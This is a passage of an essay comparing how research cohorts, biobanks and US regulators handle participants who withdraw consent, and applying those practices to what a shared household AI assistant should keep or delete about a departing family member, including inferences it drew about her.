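Suppose a researcher received a participant's height and weight before the participant withdrew, and used them to calculate her body mass index. The index is a derived variable, a value computed from the original data. When the project ends, the researcher returns the derived variables to ALSPAC. Without the flag, staff might add her body mass index to the database from which they had deleted her height and weight. Somebody copying information from old paper records could make the same mistake.

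The flag works as a suppression record, the minimum that an organisation keeps about a person so that nobody collects or restores their information again. A household assistant may need one too, since Ben could mention Dana's low mood again the next day. ALSPAC keeps a person's name on file even after they withdraw completely. Its contact record holds more than the minimum, because it also shows which completed projects used the person's data or samples.

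ALSPAC participants can rejoin at any time, but only for future data collection. In 2014, Melham and colleagues described a different practice, in which withdrawal at any level was irreversible, and suggested letting people return to an earlier level of participation. The option to rejoin ALSPAC is much more useful to someone who chose one of the lesser levels of withdrawal, because complete withdrawal destroys most of what they could return to.

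Each family member consents and withdraws independently. If a mother leaves, her adult son stays in the study unless he asks to leave too. Nobody can revoke another person's consent to give samples, not even the relatives of a participant who has died.

Children are the exception, because a parent in the study can end their child's involvement until the child turns 18, when ALSPAC asks participants for their own consent. Molloy notes that this differs from guidance under the EU's data protection regulation. The policy summarises that guidance as letting family members over 14 decide for themselves if they have the capacity. Under ALSPAC's practice, Ana or Ben could withdraw Cleo, who is 14, but not Dana.

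### Research that is already under way

Deleting a participant's data from the central database has little effect on researchers who are already working with a copy. Studies differ on whether those researchers must delete the data too.

When a participant withdraws, Norway's HUNT study deletes the data and destroys the samples it holds itself, but lets ongoing projects keep their de-identified data and material, according to the policy that Melham and colleagues quote. HUNT says it allows this because its research partners need to know they can finish what they start. CARTaGENE, a population biobank in Canada, stops accepting new requests for the person's data but does not recall data from current or completed studies. ALSPAC says it will not withdraw information from existing projects either.

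UK Biobank asks more of researchers. Finished analyses stay as they are, but researchers are supposed to stop using a withdrawn participant's data even in the middle of a project. Most of them work on a cloud platform run by the company DNAnexus. Since October 2025 they have been able to remove withdrawn participants from their projects on the platform, but at first this was voluntary. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* announced that DNAnexus would start enforcing removal on April 1, 2026. Researchers get at least two weeks' notice before they lose access to their project's database and to any file covering the whole study population that includes the withdrawn person. They regain access by completing an update that leaves the person out.

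Enforcement was due to start only three weeks before UK Biobank closed the entire platform because of the listings on Xianyu. The platform was still closed in early June. The cloud system also can't reach data that researchers downloaded to their own computers, which UK Biobank allowed from 2012 until it restricted downloads in 2024. Its contracts require researchers to delete these copies when their projects end, and the oversight committee has now recommended audits to check that they did.

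UK Biobank may well have had the strictest rule of the four studies, but for years it had no technical way to enforce it. A participant who chose "no further use" before April 2026 depended on each research team to act on that choice.

Melham and colleagues describe HUNT and CARTaGENE as each offering a single form of withdrawal. Whether a biobank offers several levels of withdrawal depends largely on whether it has the staff and systems to handle different kinds of requests. A study that can only delete everything or nothing may lose data from participants who only wanted to stop receiving letters.

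### When the person doesn't choose a level

Participants can choose a level of withdrawal only if they stay on the phone long enough to hear the options. The Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging (CLSA) must go through the options with anyone who withdraws, which takes two or three minutes, and then sends a letter confirming the choice. Its research ethics boards require it to have a default for people who don't want to discuss the options.

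Under that default, CLSA takes the person off its list of active participants and stops contacting them. Researchers can keep using everything the person has contributed, and CLSA keeps linking their information to provincial health records if they had agreed to that. Somebody who says "I want to leave" and hangs up has therefore chosen roughly what UK Biobank calls "no further contact".

This default protects the study well, but it is a doubtful reading of what the person meant. Someone too annoyed to spend three minutes on the phone seems unlikely to want the study to keep receiving their medical records. Erasing everything by default, however, would permanently destroy data that many people might have been happy to leave. Stopping new collection while keeping the existing data would avoid both problems, since the person could still ask for deletion later.

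CLSA also describes a form of withdrawal between keeping data and deleting them, in which it permanently destroys the link between the data and the person's name, address and phone number. Of these contact details, only the postal code stays with the data. CLSA keeps a small amount of identifying information under a new number to show that the person took part and withdrew. People who gave blood, urine or stool samples can have CLSA cut the link to those too, or have it destroy any samples it has stored.

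A participant who wants their data unlinked from their identity presumably has to ask for it, because CLSA could not keep adding health records to data it can no longer connect to anyone. Once the data are unlinked, the participant can't have them deleted later, because nobody can tell which data are theirs.

Melham and colleagues describe two other biobanks with different withdrawal procedures. Lifelines, in the Netherlands, lets people choose on its withdrawal form whether it will keep receiving medical information from their doctor and hospital. Sweden's LifeGene keeps a small administrative record of those who leave, stored outside its main database. It uses the record to avoid contacting them again and to study why people withdraw and whether their absence affects its findings.

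### In the United States, researchers may keep what they have

The US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) separates past data from future data more sharply than any of these studies do. Its *Guidance on Withdrawal of Subjects* (2010) covers research that the Department of Health and Human Services conducts or supports. When someone withdraws from every part of a study, the researchers must stop interacting with them and stop obtaining identifiable private information about them from any source. The researchers must also stop observing their private behaviour, which includes filming a mother and her baby at home.

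Under US rules, researchers may keep and analyse the data they already have, even if the data identify the person, as long as the analysis is within the plan that an ethics board approved. They can agree to destroy the data if the person asks, and OHRP says it doesn't want to discourage this, but the decision is the researchers'. Participants in UK Biobank can insist on "no further use", whereas participants under the US rules can only request it.

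OHRP also advises researchers to find out which parts of a study a person is withdrawing from. Its example is a trial of chemotherapy for lung cancer, with six monthly rounds followed by five years of scans and examinations. A patient who can't bear the side effects may want to stop after the second round. The researchers may ask whether the patient would still come in for the scans, and if the patient agrees, that part of the study continues.

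In trials that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, researchers must keep in the study any data they have already collected about people who leave. The FDA (2008) describes this as longstanding policy. OHRP says the reason is scientific validity, and how far that reason could apply outside medicine is a separate question. The NIH, the government's medical research agency, still gives its researchers both rules.

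Participants can also revoke, in writing, their permission to use health information covered by the federal health privacy rule. Researchers may then use the information they already have only as needed to protect the integrity of the study. In FDA-regulated research, however, keeping and analysing the data always counts as necessary for that purpose, so revoking permission does not remove existing data from a drug trial.

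OHRP recommends that researchers explain all this before people join. For FDA-regulated trials, that means telling them plainly that their data will stay if they leave. This at least lets people refuse to join, which they can no longer do if they first learn the rule when they withdraw.

### Surveys of whole households

Household panel surveys are the closest parallel in research to a shared assistant because they collect information about everyone in a home and return every year or two, whereas most cohort studies ask people mainly about themselves. In Britain's Understanding Society and Australia's HILDA survey, interviewers question the adults separately, and one adult also answers questions about the household as a whole. In the US Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), one person usually answers for the entire family. All three surveys follow people who move out, so someone can leave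 the household and stay in the survey.

Suppose Dana withdraws from a survey like the PSID while the rest of her household stays. OHRP's guidance is relevant because the NIH helps fund the PSID. The guidance does not discuss household panels, so applying it to one takes some interpretation.

The researchers may keep Dana's own earlier answers or agree to delete them. Ben's earlier answers about Dana are a harder case. US regulations define a research subject as a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains either data, by dealing with that person, or identifiable private information, so Dana can be a research subject because of what Ben told the interviewer. The researchers may keep existing data "relating to" a subject, which seems broad enough to include Ben's answers.

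OHRP's example of deletion is narrower. A researcher studying social networks in a community may agree to omit all the data collected *from* a person who asks for this. The neighbours' reports about that person would apparently stay. By the same reasoning, the survey's researchers could delete everything Dana told them and still keep Ben's report that she had been low since losing her job.

Once Dana has withdrawn completely, the researchers must not obtain more identifiable private information about her from any source, including Ben. On a plain reading, the interviewer may not ask him about Dana's health or job next year, even if he is happy to answer. The guidance is therefore much stricter about new information from Ben than about what he has already reported.

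Questions about the whole household don't fit this division well. If the interviewer asks for the household's total income, Ben can't answer correctly without counting Dana's, and leaving hers out makes the household look poorer than it is. Recording only the total can still reveal Dana's income. If Ana and Ben have each stated their own income and Cleo has none, anyone can subtract those two figures from the total to get Dana's. OHRP offers no rule for this.

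ALSPAC's policy has a similar gap. ALSPAC promises not to use the "contributions" of anyone who has completely withdrawn, but doesn't specify whether a mother's answer about her child is her contribution or the child's. If it is the mother's, the answer stays in use even after the child withdraws completely. If it is the child's, the child's withdrawal removes something the mother said and may have wanted to leave in the study.

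UK Biobank has information about people who never joined. It asked volunteers, before their first visit, to note any serious illnesses that seemed to run in their family, so a volunteer's brother may appear in the data as a relative with heart disease. If the volunteer chooses "no further use", researchers lose that answer along with the rest of the volunteer's data. The brother can't choose any of the three levels of withdrawal, because UK Biobank offers them only to participants.

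## Do the reasons for keeping research data apply to a household assistant?

Researchers who keep the data of people who have left a study give six main reasons. They say that they need the data for valid results, that others may need to check their work, and that the public benefits from the research. They also say that removing names leaves little risk, that an ethics committee supervises the study, and that participants knew the terms before they joined. If the same reasons hold in a home, the operator may keep much of what people have told the assistant about Dana.

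The source records are her message about the antidepressant, Ben's remark, the rent agreement and the messages that the other items came from, such as the one where she mentioned her nut allergy.

### Valid results

A study measures something about a large group, and people rely on the result. If the participants who withdraw differ from those who stay, removing their data makes the result wrong, so the researchers should keep the data.

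In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, 100 have a disorder, a prevalence of 10%. Fifty people then leave and withdraw their data. If five of them have the disorder, 95 of the remaining 950 do too, and the measured prevalence is still 10%. But if 30 of them have it, perhaps because the disorder makes clinic visits exhausting, only 70 of the remaining 950 do, and the measured prevalence falls to 7.4% even though nobody has recovered. The researchers could not tell from the remaining data that the figure is wrong.

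In drug trials, the FDA worries most about patients who leave because the treatment failed or made them ill. Without their data, the drug looks safer and more effective than it is, and the company may not learn of a side effect in time to protect the patients still taking it. A dishonest company could also improve its results by encouraging patients who are doing badly to withdraw.

Researchers can rarely measure this bias because they lack data on the people who left. Todd, Euden and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring it in *Procalcitonin testing combined with NEWS2 evaluation compared with usual care*. They studied a rapid blood test for patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because these patients needed urgent care, the researchers assigned 7,667 of them to the test or to usual care before asking for consent. Of these, 1,548 refused or later withdrew.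 An ethics committee let hospitals report how many of those 1,548 had died, but not share their individual records.

Within 90 days, 9.1% of patients who refused or withdrew consent had died, compared with 20.0% of consenting patients in the test group and 23.8% in the usual-care group. About 22% of all consenting patients died. Including those who refused or withdrew lowers the death rate to about 19%, though hospital records may have missed some deaths at home. Including them changes the comparison between the two groups much less, because their deaths were split almost equally, 74 and 67.

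Part of the gap may arise because only survivors can refuse. *Informed consent in critically ill adults participating to a randomized trial* reports that researchers in an intensive-care trial had to exclude 6.7% of patients over consent. All the refusals came from survivors, so the exclusions raised measured mortality. The same paper cites a Canadian study in which the patients who refused were the most severely ill. Researchers therefore can't just assume that patients who refuse are healthier and adjust for it.

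Evidence from long-term studies is less direct. Berry, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Enrolling and retaining a representative population*, found that the 21.7% of participants withdrawn from a US study of long COVID were younger than the rest, less likely to have a degree (55% against 66.5%) and more likely to report a disability. But of those withdrawn, 63% had missed three visits in a row and only 28% had declined to continue. The researchers could compare the two groups only because they still had the withdrawn participants' earlier answers.

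People in England can also opt out of having their health service records used for research. About 5% had done so by the end of June 2021, with higher rates among women and people in their thirties (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024, *NHS national data opt-outs*). In the paper's hypothetical example, anxiety and a rare cancer are unrelated, but if each affects how likely people are to opt out, the remaining records can show a link between them.

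In *National data opt out programme*, Lewis and Hardelid (2020) calculated how much such removals could distort maternity statistics in Oldham, where 10% of patients had opted out. The published share of babies with very low birth weight was 1.2%. The true share could have been from 1.1%, if no mother who opted out had such a baby, to 11.2%, if all of them did. The upper figure is a mathematical limit, not a plausible estimate. Still, the usual statistical methods for handling missing data can't narrow the range, because they need some information about the missing people.

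The harm deletion does to a study depends on how many people ask for it. *Managing withdrawals and exclusions of study participants in COVID-19-research by NUKLEUS* reports 52 complete withdrawals with deletion and 182 partial ones that left the data in place, in a group of German COVID studies with almost 7,000 participants. Even if all 52 people had a disorder that affects a tenth of participants, deleting their data would lower the measured prevalence only from 10% to about 9.3%. Deletion is more harmful in small studies, and UK Data Service's *Withdrawing consent* warns that it can be very damaging to interview studies with few participants. But it also warns that lost goodwill can outweigh whatever researchers gain by keeping the data.

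A household assistant doesn't use its data to estimate anything about a population. Deleting Dana's message about the antidepressant affects the assistant's answers about her, which she no longer wants it to give, but doesn't make its answers about Ana or Ben less accurate.

One part of the argument does apply at home, where an incomplete record can also mislead. If the operator deletes Dana's message that she has paid the March rent but keeps Ana's message about what Dana owes, the assistant may tell Ana that the rent is late.

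The operator may also want valid statistics. If the people the assistant keeps misunderstanding are the most likely to delete their recordings, its measured error rate will be too low. The operator could handle this in much the same way as the sepsis researchers, by keeping a count of errors without the conversations, so it doesn't need to leave Dana's words where her family can query them.

### Checking the work later

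Published findings can change how doctors treat people, so others must be able to check them against the data the researchers used. *Disruptive and avoidable*, a paper on European data protection law, makes this argument against giving participants an absolute right to erasure. The UK's Health Research Authority, quoted in *United Kingdom*, a paper on sending genomic data abroad, takes a similar view. The Authority says, for example, that erasing data after researchers have locked a database for analysis would seriously impair the research. According to *FAIR, safe and high-quality data*, the YOUth study in the Netherlands lets people choose whether it destroys their data but limits that choice so that others can verify published results.

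This is a good reason to keep an archived copy. It is no reason to use a person's data in new studies.

Dana's household publishes nothing, so nobody will want to reproduce the assistant's answers. The operator may have to prove that she withdrew consent and that it did what she asked, but it can do this by recording the date and scope of her request, without keeping the message about her medicine.

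The argument is stronger when the assistant has done something with consequences. If it unlocked the front door on the night of a burglary, Ana has good reason to find out who gave the instruction, even if it was Dana, who has since withdrawn her consent.

### Benefit to the public

One argument for keeping research data is that medical research can help many strangers with little burden on each participant, and this benefit may outweigh one person's wish to remove their data. *Standardising management of consent withdrawal and other clinical trial participation changes* (Cragg, Clifton-Hadley and colleagues, 2025) adds that losing outcome data unnecessarily can devalue the contributions of both the person who left and everyone else in the trial.

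Participants often care about this. Costello, Dare and colleagues (2020), in *Informing retention in longitudinal cohort studies through a social marketing lens*, interviewed 29 members of an Australian cohort. The active ones spoke of collective benefits as well as personal ones, such as learning early about an illness. But the argument won't persuade someone who now thinks the research does harm. Broekstra, Aris-Meijer and colleagues (2021), in *Motives for withdrawal of participation in biobanking*, asked 2,615 participants in the Dutch biobank Lifelines what might make them leave. The two main kinds of reason were harm to themselves and harm to society. All of them were still taking part, so they were predicting their own behaviour.

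In the household, the benefit of keeping Dana's records goes to Ana, Ben, Cleo and the operator. A private benefit can still be important, and Ana may reasonably care more about her rent than about a small contribution to cancer research. But while a cohort study can't go back and measure someone's blood pressure in 2009, the family can usually get the same information in another way. For example, Ben can ask Dana what she would like for dinner.

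An operator could reply that stored conversations help it improve the assistant for millions of people. That is closer to a public benefit, but one household's messages would add very little to the improvement, and the operator wouldn't need to keep them in the family's shared memory to use them this way.

### Removing names

Most of the harm stored data can do to someone requires a reader to know whom the data describe. Researchers replace names with codes, often without holding the key that links the two, and have little interest in any one person, so keeping the data seems to carry little risk. Some also limit what they keep. *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials*, a Canadian position statement, recommends that after a withdrawal researchers keep only the minimum needed for the main results and for safety, without names, and define this minimum before the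 study starts.

Dana's relatives could still guess who a record describes after the names are removed. Removing names can also make a record useless, since it doesn't help Ana to know only that somebody owes somebody rent.

A household assistant's memory can also be read by people who know the person it describes. A researcher who learns that participant 48213 takes an antidepressant will not treat her differently in daily life, but Dana's relatives might if they learned the same about Dana. They might also bring it up in an argument or mention it to her next landlord.

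Relatives often know the information already, and deleting Ben's remark won't make him forget that Dana has been low. But Cleo may not know, and the assistant could repeat her father's remark to her months after he has stopped thinking about it.

### Independent oversight

An ethics committee also judges whether researchers need the data. ICH, an international body that sets standards for drug trials, recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science. Only members independent of both the investigator and the company or institution behind the trial should vote. The committee reviews the trial before it starts and at intervals afterwards. In the sepsis trial, the ethics committee allowed a count of deaths among people who had refused, but no individual data from them. Someone with a stake in the trial might not have proposed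 that compromise.

Dana has no such committee. Either the operator or whichever relative holds the account decides what happens to her records, and neither could vote under the ICH standard. The operator may profit from keeping the records, and the relative may be the person she is arguing with.

An operator could appoint independent people to review its general rules for withdrawal. They could hardly review every household dispute, such as a family's disagreement about the rent, so users would have only part of the protection that research participants have.

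### Terms stated in advance

Researchers do not wrong people by keeping their data if those people knew this would happen when they joined the study. Such terms are normal. Leeds CTRU's *Important reminders and signposting*, model wording for people leaving a trial, explains that almost all studies keep the data they collected before someone left, and that the law requires researchers to tell patients this before they consent. The *UK-specific annotations to ICH E6(R3)* also call for consent materials to explain how researchers will handle someone's data after they withdraw.

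An operator could adopt this reason more easily than the other five, since it only has to write clear terms and show them to each member. But the terms would establish only that Dana had agreed to retention, and would not give the operator a purpose for it. A study has both the agreement and a scientific use for the data. In a trial, the ethics committee also approves the terms in advance, and the ICH standard bars terms that ask people to give up legal rights. Dana would not have seen any terms if Ben made the switch for the whole home.

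### What the family may need to keep

A household has some reasons of its own for keeping data, and safety is probably the best one. *Dual thrombolytic therapy with mutant pro-urokinase and small bolus alteplase* describes a stroke trial that offers a useful model. The researchers treat patients first and ask for consent later. If a patient refuses, they erase everything except an anonymised record of whether the patient had a serious brain haemorrhage or died in hospital. They keep this because patients harmed by the treatment may be especially likely to refuse, and losing their results could hide a danger to others.

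A family could be just as selective about Dana's allergy. The cook needs to know that she can't have nuts, but doesn't need the message in which she described collapsing at a wedding.

This fact mainly protects Dana, and a competent adult may usually decline protection. She can tell the others herself or put a note on the fridge. But Ana has her own interest in not poisoning her sister, and the mistake could be fatal. It seems reasonable to keep the bare fact at least until Dana confirms that the family has it somewhere else.

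The case for keeping information is stronger when it protects another person. Dana drives Cleo to school. If she had told the assistant that she sometimes faints, her wish for privacy would not justify leaving Cleo's parents unaware.

Safety can also become an excuse for keeping anything about a person's health. Ben's remark that Dana has been low might worry her relatives, but unlike an allergy, they can't clearly act on it, and Ben already knows. Old safety information can also be dangerous, because once the assistant stops collecting information about Dana, it won't learn about a new shellfish allergy, and a family that trusts the old record could serve her prawns.

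Withdrawing consent doesn't cancel a debt. Ana needs the rent amount, the dates and a list of payments, and Dana may need them too if Ana later remembers a higher figure. Neither needs Dana's explanation of why she paid late in May. If both save a copy of the agreement elsewhere, there is much less reason to keep it in the assistant.

The FDA's worry about selective withdrawal has a close parallel in household abuse. Someone who had used the assistant to threaten a partner could withdraw to destroy the evidence, or pressure the partner into withdrawing. This is a serious argument against always erasing data immediately and irreversibly. But the same records can help an abuser who is still in the home. If Dana were leaving because of Ben, he could use her calendar to find her. Evidence of abuse should therefore stay outside the shared memory, in a place where the person it incriminates can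 neither read nor delete it.

**Care.** Suppose Ana and Dana's father, who has dementia, also lives with them, and the assistant records who gives him his tablets. Dana gives him his morning dose, then withdraws her consent later that day. If the assistant deletes her entry, Ana could give him a second dose. Although the entry came from Dana, Ana has a strong claim to it because it was made for his care. Parents have a similar claim to what they need to look after a child, such as Cleo's vaccination dates. That claim weakens as Cleo grows up, and it wouldn't cover everything she has told the assistant about her friends.

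Dana may have agreed to collect Cleo from school on Thursdays, and Ben may have chosen his shifts around that. If the assistant deletes the plan without warning, Cleo could be left waiting at school. Ben's reliance on the plan justifies keeping it until he has had time to make another, but it doesn't give him a lasting claim to Dana's calendar.

A broader argument for retention applies even without an emergency. People remember what their relatives tell them and write about it in diaries, and few would say that Dana may order Ben to tear out a page. If Ben uses the assistant as a diary, his remark about Dana seems similar to a diary entry. This is a good argument for letting him keep the remark where only he can read it. It is less convincing for a shared memory, because Cleo can ask the kitchen speaker about the remark but can't normally search her father's diary.

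### Records that a team needs

Suppose one of five colleagues withdraws from the assistant her team shares. Several of the reasons for keeping research data are stronger here than in Dana's home, because a team's records often serve people outside the team.

| What she told the assistant | Who may need it later | Case for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| She approved a supplier's invoice | An auditor or the supplier | Strong, and her name must stay |
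| A product overheated when she tested it | Engineers and customers | Strong, often without her name |
| She would finish a report by Friday | Her colleagues | Lasts until someone takes over the report |
| She had a medical appointment | At most, whoever covered for her | None once the day has passed |

The argument from validity applies almost unchanged to the product test. If the testers who found faults were also the ones who withdrew, deleting their results would make the product look safer than it is, as in a drug trial. Audit also matters more, because an auditor can't tell who approved a payment from a record without a name.

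An employer can easily overstate this case, because it probably keeps the invoice in its accounting system and the test result in an engineering log, where people can check them without the assistant. Deleting the assistant's copy would then be somewhat inconvenient for the team, but no evidence would be lost. If the assistant holds the only copy, the employer can move the record to the proper system before deleting it from the shared memory.

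The employer is also no more independent than the operator, and staff may find its terms hard to refuse. Cragg and colleagues point out that trial participants who believe they must either continue with everything or stop altogether may carry on so as not to let the trial down. Similarly, an employee who could leave the shared memory only by deleting the team's test results might well stay in it to avoid letting the team down.

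## What should happen to conclusions already drawn about the person?

When somebody leaves a study, researchers may delete that person's answers, but they rarely redo analyses that already include them. Public Health Wales tells people who leave its research panel that its reports probably already include some of their answers and that it can't take those out. They can choose only whether it may use their answers in later reports.

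An operator that followed this practice could delete every message Dana sent and still keep the four derived entries: the profile fact about her antidepressant, the inference that she may move out, the meal plan and the temperature setting. Whether that would be fair depends on why researchers leave finished analyses alone. They do so because nobody can undo the analysis, changing it would falsify the record, and one person's contribution to it is negligible. These reasons need to be considered separately in a household, whereas in a large study all three often hold at once.

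### Uses that nobody can undo

Researchers can't call back published results, and, as Melham and colleagues point out, they can't always isolate one person's contribution once they have merged it into a larger summary.

Likewise, nobody can undo the meals that Dana's family has already eaten. But a derived entry is still in the database, where the software may read it again next week, and the operator can change or delete it.

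Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, propose that after a user, Alice, asks for erasure, what the company stores and does must no longer depend on her data, except where the data have already affected other people. To test this, they imagine a second history in which everyone else sends exactly the same messages but Alice never uses the service. What the company holds after the erasure should be something it could plausibly have held in that history. For example, if Bob copied Alice's post from a public bulletin board and posted it himself, the board must delete Alice's post but can keep Bob's copy, because it arrived in his message.

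Suppose the assistant told Ana that Dana might move out, and Ana replied, "Remind me to advertise the room in March." Under this standard, the assistant may keep the reminder because Ana asked for it, but it may not keep its inference about Dana unchanged, because that inference draws on Dana's calendar.

Cohen and colleagues reject an older, stricter standard under which nobody could ever tell whether Alice had used the service. No shared assistant could meet that standard, because it would have to keep Ben from ever seeing anything Dana had added. Their own standard leaves a gap for Dana, because it requires removing the influence of what she supplied but not of what others supplied about her. Ben's remark about her mood would stay, along with anything the software concluded from that remark alone.

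### When a change would falsify the record

The FDA has an ethical as well as a scientific reason for keeping a trial's data complete. If removing data makes the results invalid, participants accepted the trial's risks for nothing.

A similar argument applies to some records outside research. In an example from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, a family doctor diagnoses an illness that the patient turns out not to have. The medical record should probably keep the wrong diagnosis next to the correct finding, because keeping both accurately shows how the doctor treated the patient.

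This reason covers entries that record an event, such as "On May 3 the assistant told Ana that Dana might move out." That record could be important if Ana then promised the room to somebody else. "Dana may move out" is only a claim about Dana, and deleting it doesn't falsify the history. An operator might keep the May 3 entry in case of a dispute, but that doesn't justify letting the assistant keep using the claim in its answers.

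### A share too small to notice

Suppose *n* people have an average of *m*, and someone whose value is *x* leaves. The remaining values add up to *nm* − *x*, so the new average is (*nm* − *x*)/(*n* − 1). The average shifts by (*m* − *x*)/(*n* − 1).

In a cohort of 500,000, removing someone whose blood pressure is 60 units above average lowers the average by 60/499,999, or about 0.0001. A figure published to one decimal place would almost certainly stay the same. But if the researchers also reported an average for the 20 participants with a rare disease, and this person was one of them and 60 units above that average too, removing them would lower it by 60/19, or about 3.2. Whether the effect of removing someone is negligible depends on the size of the group behind each result, which can be much smaller than the whole study.

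In the four-person household, Dana prefers 24 degrees and the others prefer 19, 19 and 18, so the average is 20. Without Dana, the average falls by (24 − 20)/3, or about 1.3 degrees, to 18.7, and people would feel the difference.

The average isn't anonymous. If Ana, Ben and Cleo compare their preferences, they can multiply the average of 20 degrees by four, subtract their own total of 56 and get Dana's 24. If the software had rounded the average to a whole degree, they could tell only that her preference was between 22 and 26, but they would still know that she likes the house warmest.

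Recalculating the setting after Dana withdraws makes this easier still. Cleo could work out Dana's figure without knowing anybody else's preference, from the change in the setting from 20 for four people to 18.7 for three. Four times 20 is 80, three times 18.7 is about 56, and the difference is about 24. Few people would mind their family knowing this, and Dana's probably knows already, but the same calculation would work on more sensitive averages, such as the amount each adult spends on alcohol.

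Cohen and colleagues define a negligible share precisely using differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to a result so that one person's data barely affect it. The probability of getting any possible result with the person's data is at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times the probability without them, plus a very small allowance, and the same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. If ε is 0.1 and the allowance is zero, including someone's data makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Under their standard, a company that meets such a condition can ignore a deletion request for that result, because the person's data had almost no influence on it.

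A family of four can't use this method. If preferences can range from 16 to 24 degrees, one person changing their answer can move the average by two degrees. Even with a much weaker guarantee (ε = 1), the usual kind of noise would typically put the setting about two degrees off, which is too inaccurate for a thermostat. Improvements to the operator's model are the only thing it might derive from Dana's information that would draw on enough people to make her share negligible.

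### What Dana never said

The inference that she may move out raises a further problem, because Dana never told the assistant anything of the kind. Such entries are fairly common. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about 65 people, who had donated their chat histories. In 96% of cases the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. They then had a language model judge how well each person's history supported the entries:

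| Support in the user's history | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. The guess is reasonable, but someone buying a present for a nephew might ask the same thing. The figures may overstate the problem somewhat, since the judging model didn't have access to files that users had uploaded. They also come from individual accounts, where people mostly talk about themselves. An assistant that draws on what relatives say about each other probably has more chances to get things wrong.

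Errors could also build on one another. Dash and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's earlier memories shape later ones. On average, 84% of the words in a memory entry matched the user's history when the researchers included memories from past conversations, compared with 70% when they used only the current conversation and its memories. This is weak evidence, since any longer text will contain more matching words. Still, an assistant that had stored "Dana may move out" could leave her out of the family's plans for August, and those plans might later seem to confirm that she was leaving.

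Dana may have shared her calendar so that the family could plan dinners. That does not mean she agreed to let software work out whether she wants to leave. A clause about "personalisation" in the terms would hardly settle whether she did, because she could not have known which conclusions the software would draw. Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* describes such inferences as often non-intuitive and unverifiable, which makes them hard to consent to in advance.

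Dana's consent could also cover only her own contribution, and the inference used Ben's remark as well. Munch and Mainz discuss a related problem in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, in which what people share about themselves lets others infer things about someone else. For example, Ben might have told the assistant only that he was thinking of turning Dana's room into an office. Dana would have had no chance to refuse consent for that message.

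She also can't ask the operator to delete an inference she doesn't know about. If her withdrawal covered only the entries she could name, the most troubling ones would remain. The operator should therefore treat her withdrawal as covering inferences about her whether or not she mentions them.

Suppose the assistant's inference that Dana will move out is wrong, and the flat viewings in her calendar were for a friend. Correcting the entry may be harder than deleting it. According to *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, European law requires people who want a correction to give objectively verifiable evidence that the new version is accurate, which is a problem for predictions and emotional states. Dana can't prove that she won't move out, and to explain the viewings she would have to tell the assistant about her friend when she is trying to tell it less.

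The ICO suggests that a record of a disputed opinion should make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose opinion it is. Labelling the entry "a guess by the software, from Ben's remark and Dana's calendar" would help while Dana still uses the assistant. After she withdraws, the label would help her little, because her relatives could still read the guess.

### Do conclusions belong to whoever drew them?

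An operator could reply that the conclusion belongs to it, even though the calendar was Dana's, because its software drew the conclusion. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends a version of this view called the Inference Principle, under which anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anybody's right to privacy.

In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom that he is on dialysis. Tom is a doctor and knows that people on dialysis have failing kidneys, which Smith doesn't know, so Tom infers that Smith's kidneys are failing. Tom learned one fact from Smith and the other from a textbook, both legitimately, and Mainz asks where in this process a wrong could have occurred. The reasoning resembles Robert Nozick's theory of property, which holds that any distribution that arises from a just starting point by just steps is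 itself just.

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that people can waive their right to privacy only intentionally, so they keep that right over anything they didn't realise they were revealing. They imagine an actress who posts her DNA sequence online to encourage others to donate their DNA. A researcher works out from the sequence that she has a rare genetic disorder and tells the newspapers. He seems to have wronged her, even though she published the sequence herself.

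Rumbold and Wilson accept an awkward consequence of their view. In one of their examples, someone deduces from cues at a family meal that their sister has lost her job. If they know she has been trying to keep this private, the deduction infringes her privacy. Rumbold and Wilson soften this by adding that people have no duty to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing, although they may still have a duty not to spread them.

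Mainz answers that this asks too much. In Mainz's example, Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck tend to vote Republican, and his neighbour Jones wants to keep his politics private. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, Tim ought to cover his ears when Jones starts talking about his new truck, to avoid inferring Jones's politics.

This argument is persuasive about people, because nobody could live with a sister if they were forbidden to draw conclusions about her. It is less persuasive about software, because an operator can decide which kinds of conclusion its software stores without restricting what people learn about each other.

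Mainz also applies the principle to computers, but it gives the operator less support than the operator needs. Mainz assumes that the inference is correct, so the argument doesn't cover a false entry about Dana moving out. The principle also requires that the operator obtained the underlying information legitimately, which is doubtful if Ben connected Dana's calendar without asking her. In a footnote, Mainz says we normally think that a company such as Google should make no further inferences about people who withdraw their consent, though its earlier inferences did not violate anyone's rights.

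The footnote leaves open what the company may do with the inferences it has already made. But an assistant stores an inference to use it later. If Ben asks for help booking a summer holiday and the assistant suggests a cottage for three, it has drawn a new conclusion from the old one. Someone who accepts Mainz's whole argument could therefore still think the operator should stop using the entry once Dana withdraws consent.

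People also object to inferences in practice. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned the public Twitter posts of people a user followed and alerted the user if somebody seemed to be struggling. It did not ask or tell those people. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the posts were public, but after an angry response it permanently took the app offline nine days after launch, as Rumbold and Wilson recount. The anger suggests that many people who share a remark don't think they have also handed over whatever software can conclude about their mental health, though it doesn't prove that the app violated anyone's rights.

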